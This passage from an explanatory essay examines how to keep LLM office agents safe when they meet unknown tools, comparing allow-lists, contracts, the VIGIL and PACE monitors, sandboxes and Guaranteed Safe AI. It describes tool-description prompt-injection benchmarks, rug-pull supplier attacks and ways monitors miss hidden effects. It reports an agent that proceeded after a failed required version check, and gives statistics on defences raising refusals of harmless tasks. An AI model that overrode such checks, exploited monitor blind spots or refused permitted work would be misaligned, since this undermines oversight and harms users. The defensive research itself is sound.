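A flow checker such as FIDES also fails, because it needs a list of the stored data each tool may read and write, and nobody has written one for `sync_notes`. If the checker assumes that the tool uses only its arguments, it finds nothing secret in the call and allows it. The private note then leaks, and the colleagues' text enters the assistant's history labelled "trusted". The harness also has no maximum price to reserve for the call under Rule 3.

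We could avoid naming tools by writing a rule about all of them:

G ∀u (call(u) ∧ sends_out(u) → O permitted(u))

Under this formula, the assistant may call a tool u that sends data outside only if the user has permitted u at some earlier point. The formula also applies to tools that didn't exist when the developer wrote it, so they don't need new rules, but someone still has to classify each one, for example by deciding whether sends_out(sync_notes) is true. Willison (2025), in *MCP Colors*, describes a similar scheme by Tim Kellogg that marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action. The agent then avoids combining the two colours. Kellogg calls labelling every tool and data source "The Chore".

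Classifying tools hardly helps if one of them is a command line or a code interpreter, because the same tool name covers listing a folder, deleting it and sending it to a stranger. The labelling function has to examine the argument, which is itself a program. The monitor in *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 95.8% of the rule violations in 152 recorded runs, but only 63.9% without its ability to interpret the arguments of commands and scripts.

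Even the full command may not contain enough information to detect a violation. In one of these runs, the agent started a script named `secure_archive.py`, which wrote an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between the two steps. The monitor missed the violation because both steps happened inside the script and left no events in the trace.

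### How new tools reach an agent

Many tools come from servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Under *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's current specification, each tool has a unique name and a description of the input it accepts. Servers usually add a plain-language description, and the language model chooses tools from this information, without access to their code.

An agent's own call can change a server's list of tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, a guide for programmers, describes a tool, `enable_reports`, that adds another tool, `sprint_report`, to the server when an agent calls it. Under the protocol's July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server may notify only clients that have subscribed to such changes. The server doesn't store notifications for a client whose connection has dropped, so a well-designed harness fetches the list again after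 reconnecting.

Developers also distribute *skills*, which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tool interfaces. A skill can change an agent's behaviour without adding a tool, for example by telling the model to include more detail in every email.

A third source is the agent itself, which may be the easiest to control, provided that the harness runs the new code in an interpreter that checks every tool call inside it. If the assistant writes a function that can only call `read_notes` and `send_mail`, the function can affect only what those two tools can, so its name doesn't matter for monitoring. Languages that track labels through generated code, such as LLMbda, work this way. This limit doesn't apply to a script that can start any program.

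### How often descriptions are wrong

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions of tools with their code. Let Φ stand for what a tool does and Ψ for its side effects, each as described (claim) and as implemented (act). A description is inconsistent with the code if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim

The second condition allows a description to list side effects that never happen, but not to leave out any that do.

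The study covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, and 2,170 of the tools had no description. A language model compared the other tools' descriptions with their code and found inconsistencies in 1,907 of them, or 11.2%. These inconsistent tools were on 35% of the servers. If an agent used three of the servers, picked at random, there would be about a 73% chance (1 − 0.65³) that at least one had such a tool.

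In about three quarters of the cases, the tool's main function differed from its description. Most often the code didn't do something listed in the description, but one tool described as giving weather forecasts looked up exchange rates instead. The remaining quarter mainly involved undisclosed side effects, such as changing files or sending data to an outside server. Such side effects matter most for a tool like `sync_notes`, and roughly 3% of the tools with descriptions had them.

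People checked 400 of the model's verdicts. They rejected 8 of 200 reported inconsistencies and found 5 inconsistencies among 200 tools that the model had passed. If these error rates hold for the whole set, the true proportion is closer to 13% than 11%. The study doesn't establish how many suppliers meant to deceive, since a programmer may forget to update a description.

A correct description may also become outdated. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and later versions of servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Many of these changes were probably harmless improvements, but any of them could invalidate an earlier review.

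*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 37,160 version changes in a public registry of servers. The registry keeps earlier versions of a server's description, package names and network addresses, but not of its tool definitions. It therefore has no record of changes in what a tool does, and the study could not count them.

According to *ETDI* (2025), client software typically doesn't check a tool's definition again once the user has approved the tool. A dishonest supplier can offer a harmless tool, wait for approval and then change it, which security researchers call a *rug pull*. A client could store a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved definition and compare it with the current one before every call. This would detect a new description or input format, but not new code behind the same definition on the supplier's server.

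### Refusing what nobody has reviewed

The simplest repair is *default denial*, in which the harness refuses every tool that isn't on a reviewed list. The agent can then use only reviewed tools, so a proof about the agent with those tools still holds when `sync_notes` appears, even if the harness has no information about the new tool. The proof assumes that the reviewed tools stay the same. An office can ensure this for a tool on its own computers by fixing the version, but for a remote tool it has to trust the supplier not to change it.

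The disadvantage is that the agent can't use a harmless new tool until someone has reviewed it. If the list also restricts commands and arguments, it blocks much ordinary work. In the VIGIL study, Progent, a system that turns policies into lists of permitted calls, blocked 47 of 80 harmless runs because its lists rarely included every safe command, path and argument. It also missed 32 of the 72 runs with violations, because a forbidden sequence can consist of individually permitted calls.

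How much a list of permitted tools increases refusals also depends on the model. Li and colleagues, who developed PACE, tested such a list on MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool descriptions. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the list reduced the success rate of the strongest group of attacks from 86.9% to 16.3%, but the model's refusals rose from 28.0% to 55.8%. With Qwen-3.8-27B, attack success fell from 32.5% to 0.7%, and refusals rose only from 0.2% to 2.5%.

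A milder version asks the user before running an unknown tool. The Model Context Protocol has optional annotations that describe a tool, such as whether it is read-only or limited to a closed set of data. According to a post by the protocol's maintainers (2026), a tool without annotations counts as possibly destructive and able to reach the outside world, so a client can ask for confirmation by default. But a user who confirms `sync_notes` knows only its name and description, so this protection is no more reliable than the description.

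### Contracts for open systems

A program that calls library functions whose source code isn't available is an *open system*, meaning that its behaviour depends on an environment it doesn't control. In 1996, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi studied how to check that such a system obeys a rule in every possible environment, much as the oracle model covers every possible language model. Few useful rules hold in every environment, so engineers often state assumptions about the environment. In the early 1980s, Cliff Jones developed a method of this kind for parallel programs, in which each program guarantees certain behaviour as long as the others behave as it assumes.

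Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the modern definition. A contract consists of a set of variables V, a set A of behaviours that we assume of the environment, and a set G of behaviours that the component guarantees. Let ⟦M⟧ be the behaviours of component M, and let Ā contain all behaviours outside A. M satisfies the contract if

⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ Ā

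For the office assistant, A could require that tools keep private notes on the user's computer, and G could require that colleagues never receive them. If `sync_notes` uploads the notes, the run belongs to Ā. The assistant then satisfies its contract even though the notes have leaked. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't protect the user because its assumption is false.

Engineers have long reasoned about components this way, but traditionally they chose the component and could test it against its contract before connecting it. An agent may receive a tool mid-run with a description that only its supplier has checked, and the language model then decides whether to use it. The new tool may also perform actions for which V has no variable.

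In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose making such contracts machine-readable and requiring every tool to have labels for its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and the trustworthiness of its output. A harness could then block private data from flowing into any tool labelled "external write", including one added during the run.

Doshi and colleagues modelled a calendar agent with tools for listing events, changing them and sending email. Alloy, a program that checks every run up to a fixed length, found leaks in the model without policies. Adding the policies removed these leaks and still allowed harmless rescheduling. The check assumes that the labels are correct. They consider this reasonable for a company's own tools, but note that an open market would need something more, such as certification. The protocol's maintainers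 call the existing annotations hints, and clients must not trust hints from an untrusted server, since a supplier can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

ContrAgent, built by Xiao and colleagues, applies contracts to the agent and treats the tools as part of the agent's environment. The developer writes these contracts by filling in the names in fixed templates, such as "the agent calls tool T", "argument f of T matches this pattern" and "the agent has used at most N tokens". ContrAgent compiles each assumption and guarantee into an automaton, and blocks any call that would permanently violate either.

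One test of ContrAgent used customer-service procedures from seven domains and an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without enforcement, the agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks but refrained from only 32% of the forbidden ones. With ContrAgent, it completed 90% and refrained from 98%. When the procedure was in the prompt but not enforced, the figures were 64% and 94%. In a replay of AgentDojo runs by 22 models, ContrAgent reduced successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. However, its list of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's own solutions, which a real office wouldn't have.

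These tests involved only known tools. Xiao and colleagues point out that developers can reuse a set of contracts with another model if it has the same tool interface, but a new tool changes that interface. The term "the agent calls `pay`" is false when the agent calls `sync_notes`, whatever `sync_notes` does. The token limit still works because it doesn't refer to any tool. ContrAgent can also check an assumption against a tool's result and withhold the result from the agent, but only after the tool has run.

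### Rules from a skill's documentation

VIGIL takes its vocabulary from the run, so a developer doesn't have to list the tools in advance. It also gets many of its rules from the documentation of the skills that the agent uses. It works in these steps:

1. It converts every tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and a short extract of the output.
2. It collects all the actions, argument names and values that have occurred in the run.
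3. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, translates the skill's documentation into temporal rules that may use only this vocabulary. Ordinary code rejects a rule that contains any other term.
4. A constraint solver checks the rules against the events and identifies the call that broke a rule.

If a document requires a file to be validated before use, VIGIL can link that rule to the specific file in the current run. The main test used 152 runs from office, operational and engineering tasks.

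| System | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge of the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run on average, including about 4 seconds for the translation. The translation also caused some false alarms. In one case, the documentation restricted bulk calendar changes, but the translated rule omitted "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment.

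Li and colleagues also applied VIGIL to 216 runs with published skills, replacing outside programs with harmless stand-ins. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and they confirmed 34 of them. For example, a skill from Databricks required the agent to stop if a command-line program was older than a certain version. The version check failed, but the agent used the program anyway.

The name `sync_notes` enters VIGIL's vocabulary when the tool is first called. The translating model must then connect the tool to a rule against uploading private notes, which it may fail to do if the only evidence is a misleading description. VIGIL also treats anything missing from the trace as not having happened. This *closed-world* assumption lets it prove that a forbidden event is absent, but if `sync_notes` uploads the notes internally, VIGIL treats that upload as absent too.

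It also matters who writes the documentation. VIGIL's security analysis assumes that the people who run the agent have approved the rules. PACE (Li et al.) describes what can happen without that approval, when an attacker who writes a skill's documentation controls both the instructions the agent follows and the standard a reviewer uses to judge them.

### Deciding at the moment of the call

Li and colleagues prove that it isn't always safe for an office to inspect each new tool once and then let it run without further checks. Their argument uses the mail add-on whose instructions call for a fixed template in one version and a password in the other. Suppose an inspection gives both versions the same verdict, and an attacker can create a situation in which the second version leaks the password. If the inspection is sound, it can't exempt the second version from later checks, so it can't exempt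 the first either, even though the first is harmless.

The theorem doesn't apply to an inspection that can tell the versions apart. If the code always sends a fixed text, for example, reading the code is enough to know what it sends. But reading the code isn't enough if `sync_notes` uploads whatever text the model supplies, because that text depends on the model's instructions and the rest of its prompt.

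More evidence is available just before a call runs, when the harness has the actual arguments, a record of what the agent has read, and the user's request. PACE therefore makes its decision at this point:

1. It freezes the call's arguments and looks up where each value came from.
2. It lists the effects of the call, using a *schema* that describes what the tool can change and which arguments determine the change.
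3. It checks whether protected data or untrusted text could reach an unsafe effect, and whether the user's request authorises every effect.
4. It allows, changes or refuses the call, and records the outcome for later decisions.

PACE refuses any call to a tool without a schema, so at first it blocks calls to `sync_notes`, as default denial would. Once someone supplies a schema, the protection depends on what the schema contains. The guarantees don't cover hidden effects, such as a payment that the schema leaves out.

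On eight benchmarks with three models each, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for the lowest in 14. In AgentDojo, the strongest group of attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna always succeeded without a defence and succeeded 8.1% of the time with PACE. The proportion of completed tasks fell from 73.8% to 72.1%. In another test, a program searched for new attacks on 30 AgentDojo cases and succeeded in 21 of them without PACE. It succeeded in none with PACE, although that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.4%.

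The strongest theorem about PACE doesn't cover the version in these tests, in which a call blocked by the check on data paths can still run if the check on effects approves it. Always enforcing the path check would probably make PACE much less useful, since using that check alone in a smaller experiment on AgentDojo reduced the share of tasks completed from 76.8% to 13.6%. Li and colleagues also fixed all the schemas before the final runs, so the results show how well PACE protects known tools but don't show how well it would work with unknown ones.

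### Files and network connections

A program on the user's computer must send a request to the operating system to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. A *sandbox* restricts these requests. The types of request are fixed, so a new tool can combine them but can't add new ones. A rule such as "no connection except to the mail server" needs no update when the `sync_notes` tool is added, and it also applies to a script that nobody has read. The protocol's maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

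The sandbox doesn't know what the actions mean. It may record that `sync_notes` read a file and sent four kilobytes to some address, but not whether those bytes were a payment or a shopping list. It also can't enforce a rule such as "validate this result before using it", as Li and colleagues observe in the VIGIL study. The office has to restate its rules in terms of files and connections:

- For Rule 1, only one small program has the bank password and a connection to the bank. It pays an invoice only after someone has approved that invoice by clicking a button.
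- For Rule 2, the reasons for busy slots are in a file that neither the assistant nor its tools can open. The sandbox also blocks online sources that contain them.
- For Rule 3, a separate gateway holds the passwords for all paid services and reserves money before it passes on a request.

A remote tool runs on its supplier's computer, which the sandbox doesn't control. Once the sandbox lets `sync_notes` contact its server, it can't stop the server from showing the notes to colleagues. If the user has already connected the online notebook to the office's bank account, the server can also pay an invoice without using the small program. To prevent that, either the sandbox has to block `sync_notes` from contacting the server, or the office has to remove the notebook's access to the account.

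The next table shows whether each rule survives when an unknown tool appears, assuming that the rule held for the known tools.

| Repair | Rule 1: approval before payment | Rule 2: times independent of the reasons | Rule 3: five-dollar limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default denial | yes | yes | yes |
| Declared labels or contracts | if the supplier has declared the payment | if the labels are true and keep the reasons out of the prompt | if the declared maximum price is true |
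| VIGIL | if the payment is visible in the trace and the translated rule covers it | no | no |
| PACE, before the tool has a schema | yes | yes | yes |
| PACE, with a schema | if the schema includes the payment | no | if the schema includes every charge |
| Sandbox | if no tool can make the bank pay directly | if no tool can obtain the reasons | if no tool can spend money directly |

VIGIL can't enforce Rule 2 because it examines one run at a time, and its rule language can't add up charges for Rule 3. Li and colleagues state that PACE doesn't establish noninterference, which Rule 2 requires in a weakened form.

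For Rules 1 and 3, the sandbox seems the best choice for the office, because there are only a few ways to spend its money and a small program can guard each of them. The assistant can then try new tools without risking a breach of either rule. Rule 2 is harder to protect with a sandbox, because the reason for a busy slot may appear in any email or note, and any tool that returns text could bring it into the prompt. Default denial is safer for such tools.

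## Does a proof about the surrounding software make the agent safe?

The small program that holds the bank password can enforce Rule 1 no matter what tools the assistant acquires. But the office adopted its rules to prevent harm, and a proof that the harness enforces them doesn't by itself show that the assistant does no harm.

Let E be the set of the assistant's effects on the world and H the set of harmful effects. M contains the effects that pass through the harness. R′ contains the effects that comply with the rules according to the harness's records, and R contains the effects that actually comply.

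| Premise | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The harness mediates every effect | E ⊆ M |
| The harness lets through only what its records show to be permitted | M ⊆ R′ |
| Labels and tool descriptions are true, so whatever looks permitted is permitted | R′ ⊆ R |
| The rules capture what matters, so nothing permitted is harmful | R ∩ H = ∅ |
| Therefore no effect is harmful | E ∩ H = ∅ |

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. Formal methods can prove one of them, M ⊆ R′, which is a statement about the harness's code. The other three also depend on bank employees, suppliers, users and outside servers.

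### The premise that engineers can prove

*PerMIT* (2026), a defence for agents with long-term memory, includes a proof of this type, checked in Lean. One theorem shows that, under stated conditions, the agent's operations and replies are the same in two runs with different attacks, whatever strategy the agent follows. The checked proof covers the single-user version, but not the federated protocol or the bounds on probabilities. The researchers had to correct their specification while formalising it.

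Such proofs are getting cheaper. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote 125,000 lines of Lean proofs for cryptographic code, at an average cost of a few dollars per line of verified Rust. If a 2,000-line harness is no harder to verify per line, its proof would cost several thousand dollars.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about the compiled code of libsignal, the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), AI agents wrote the proofs, human experts reviewed every specification, and the verification took four weeks. The proof is about 6.5 million lines long and depends on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. It assumes that low-level cryptographic components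 are correct, and it doesn't cover the whole app or the phone it runs on.

### The other premises in the office

Mediation fails if the assistant can reach the bank by another route, though a sandbox can prevent this. It can also fail when a person acts on what the assistant says. Suppose the assistant tells its user that a supplier has changed banks, and the user pays the new account from a phone. The harness handled the message but not the payment. The office could count only the message as the assistant's effect, which makes E ⊆ M true again. But then the message has to count as harmful, and no rule forbids sending it.

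Records can be false even if the harness works correctly. Suppose the user approves invoice 114 on Monday, and on Tuesday someone changes the supplier's account number in the register. On Wednesday the assistant calls a tool described as "pays the approved invoice", which sends the money to the account now in the register. The trace shows an approval followed by a payment, but the user approved a payment to a different account. The harness can prevent this by storing the account and amount at approval and comparing them with the payment.

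The premise that the rules are adequate can fail while the other premises hold. Suppose a supplier bills the office for 50 chairs at 90 dollars each but delivered only five. The user recognises the supplier's name and clicks "approve", the assistant pays 4,500 dollars, and the office loses 4,050 dollars. Rule 1 still holds because a person approved the invoice, Rule 2 because the assistant proposed no meeting, and Rule 3 because the run cost 12 cents.

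We can write a rule against this mistake:

G ∀i (pay(i) → amount(i) ≤ price(i) × delivered(i))

A monitor can enforce this rule if the office records its deliveries. The rule wouldn't help if someone had ordered the wrong chairs, and somebody has to think of a separate rule for each further mistake.

Bad advice is harder to rule out. Suppose the user asks whether the office can leave its premises at the end of the month. The assistant overlooks a clause that requires six months' notice and answers yes. The user signs a new lease, and the office owes rent on both buildings. The assistant sent its own user one permitted message, disclosed no secret and made no payment. To block that message, the harness would need a rule against harmful advice, which none of the basic terms so far can express.

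If the premises fail only occasionally, the chance of harm is at most the sum of their chances of failure. Suppose the chance of failure on each payment is 0.01% for mediation, 0.1% for the records and 1% for the rules. The chance of harm is then at most 1.11% per payment, and even a perfect proof that M ⊆ R′ does not lower that bound.

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed it on Mars in 2021. The proof covered faults in the program, but not the physical landing or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. Eliminating every software fault would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

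### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to bring the outside world into the proof. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

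Without a world model, as they point out, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, such as Rule 1. Whether a piece of advice leaves the office with two rents to pay is an outcome, so a proof about it has to include what the user does next.

The aim is a quantitative guarantee. In the strongest form, the verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification for every input. A weaker form is a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. For the lease question it might be

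P_W(loss from advice > 1,000 dollars) ≤ 0.0001

where P_W is the probability according to world model W. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a limit that approaches the true value as the verifier gets more computing time.

They argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in very capable systems, because it relies on real use resembling the tests. They compare this to the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

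The proposal can be met to different degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, which has none, to Level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. The office's rules are at Level 3 because they are hand-written formulas for limited properties. A formula whose terms depend on a learned labeller is at Level 4. World models have a similar scale, on which trained simulators that nobody can inspect rank below causal models that human experts have fully audited.

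A guarantee is only as good as its world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably satisfies the specification according to the model will satisfy it in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model's error rate per step, ε, is 1 in 10,000, the probability of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 90%. Someone still has to estimate ε by observing the model, and an attacker can raise it by looking for situations that the model gets wrong.

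Dalrymple and colleagues use harmful advice as an example of something difficult to specify. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the recipient. One could instead forbid advice that the AI system "believes" to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A simpler substitute, such as "the answer cites a clause of the lease", may correlate with good advice only until a system optimises for it.

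Human behaviour causes a related problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as nondeterministic, so that the proof has to cover every reaction in a given set. This works well for Rule 1, since the harness can wait for the click whether the user approves the invoice, refuses it or goes home. For the lease, a set of every possible reaction includes the user signing a new contract within the hour, so the proof can't give a useful limit on the loss. A smaller set could give one, but the office would need evidence that its users never react outside that set.

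Nora Ammann, who now directs the British research programme described below, answers critics of the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One reader of the post asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes everything people might do. A model that allowed every behaviour would be sound, so the difficulty is excluding enough behaviour to make the proof useful.

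### Does the world resist modelling?

A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe the world correctly. Dickson thinks we can't build accurate enough models for most of the threats that matter. Carmakers use formal verification on parts of self-driving cars, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Structural engineers calculate how likely a bridge is to fail, and Dickson insists that these results are estimates rather than guarantees.

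The main example is a machine that synthesises DNA. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need the body's initial state as input. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took researchers at Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

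Dickson's misinformation example is closer to the office assistant. Someone might post a chatbot's answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so a developer can't tell whose mind to model. A genuine photograph can also mislead out of context, which makes it hard even to define what the proof should exclude.

Martinez Suñe replies that Dickson describes the approach unfairly, because it doesn't require a failure rate of 0%; the specification can allow a small probability of harm. This answers the complaint about absolute guarantees, but proving a limit of 0.01% also requires an accurate enough model.

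Another reader objects that the DNA proposal was about narrower questions, such as whether a synthesizer can make certain known pathogens. This seems the better reply, because a machine can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a human body. But the proof would then not cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, much as Rule 1 doesn't cover an invoice for too many chairs.

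Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

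This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to limit the harm from every output the system might produce. A model good enough for the attacker may therefore be far too coarse for the verifier. The argument also doesn't apply to ordinary mistakes, because the assistant can misread a lease without being able to predict anything.

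### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and argues that formal methods are difficult because of the gaps between them. He objects to Guaranteed Safe AI because "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", since its developers still have to convince everyone that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and examining directly why it would or wouldn't.

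Moving a problem can be worthwhile if it becomes smaller. In the Signal proof, people have to trust 26,000 lines, which a team of experts can review, so that Lean can check 6.5 million. In the office, Rule 1 reduces "no payment without approval" to a small program and a button, both of which an engineer can inspect. The lease question doesn't shrink this way, because a specification of good legal advice would have to settle much the same questions as the advice itself.

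Advocates respond that people should design systems so that a proof is possible, instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple gives this test for an AI model: "can you write code that carries a proof verified by a trusted kernel?" The kernel is the small program that checks proofs.

*Provably Safe AI*, by Max Tegmark, describes how his team trained a neural network to add numbers, used an automated tool to turn what the network had learned into Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. The user can then run the code instead of the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example but takes it as a sign that the approach is possible. He would make it illegal to release artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it already is to release medicines without them.

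Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for making general AI systems safe. He expects machine learning to outperform explicit programs at the tasks it does best, so people will go on using learned systems for those. He also thinks that AI tools won't stay tools for long, since anyone can put one in a loop and let it act. Both points seem right for the office, which can replace the payment step with verified code but bought the assistant largely to read messy emails and answer questions.

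*Position*, a 2025 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that trustworthy agents need both language models and formal methods, because language models make formal tools easier to use and formal tools catch the language models' mistakes. In its example, GPT-4o wrote a formal model of a car's locks that allowed the driver to lock the key inside. A model checker returned the sequence of actions that locked the key inside, and GPT-4o corrected the formal model so that the driver can leave the key in the car only while the door is open.

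The example supports the paper's case for catching errors in logic. It works because "the key is never locked inside" is easy to state. In the proposed system, a language model writes both the formal model and the properties to check. If it misinterprets the request, the same error may appear in both, and the check will pass.

### What Safeguarded AI had delivered by late 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced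 two of nine application projects, one on automated business processes and one on coordinating devices in the power grid.

In November 2025, ARIA dropped an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning, because general AI models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to gain the needed abilities anyway. Later it cancelled the second phase of the applications in energy, medicine and similar fields, and turned to cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on open-source tools that many AI agents can use to produce verified software, and it ends in late 2027.

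The application results so far are preparatory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page features a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains that has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. ARIA mentions no deployed system with a quantitative safety guarantee. In its first cybersecurity call, it offered each team 2.5 to 3.5 million pounds to build verified components, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. In early December 2026, the *Safeguarded AI* page still listed the announcement of the successful teams as upcoming.

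This record doesn't prove Dickson right, since ARIA cites the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, not a failure to model supply chains or power grids. But the cancelled second phase would have tested whether guarantees can cover physical outcomes. Work on cybersecurity tests an easier claim, for which there is already good evidence. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter.

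Ammann also agrees with the critics about part of the problem. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust increasingly rests on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to help people write and audit both, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

### What each side would have to show

There is little disagreement about using proofs for small mechanisms. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, and Dickson calls it useful for software inside larger systems. Neither would object to a proof about the program that holds the bank password. They disagree with the advocates about harms such as bad advice, manipulation and new pathogens, because nobody has yet written a specification that rules out these harms and still leaves the system useful.

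To make their case, the advocates could choose one such harm in advance, for instance costly advice about leases. They would publish the specification and the world model, and let an outside team search for harmful answers that the verifier certifies. They would also have to report how many good answers the verifier rejects.

A clean result on ordinary questions wouldn't show that the world model is useful, because the office could get the same evidence by testing an assistant without one. The world model has to be useful on unfamiliar leases and against people who are trying to make the assistant fail, where test results no longer apply.

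The sceptics need to show more than that a human body is impossible to simulate, because a coarse model may be enough for a particular guarantee. They could show that in such a trial, every specification strict enough to stop the harmful answers also stops most of the useful ones. Hatfield-Dodds's preference for threat modelling could also be tested by giving two teams the same assistant and the same budget. One team would build a world model and the other would look for threats directly, and independent attackers would then count the harms each had missed.
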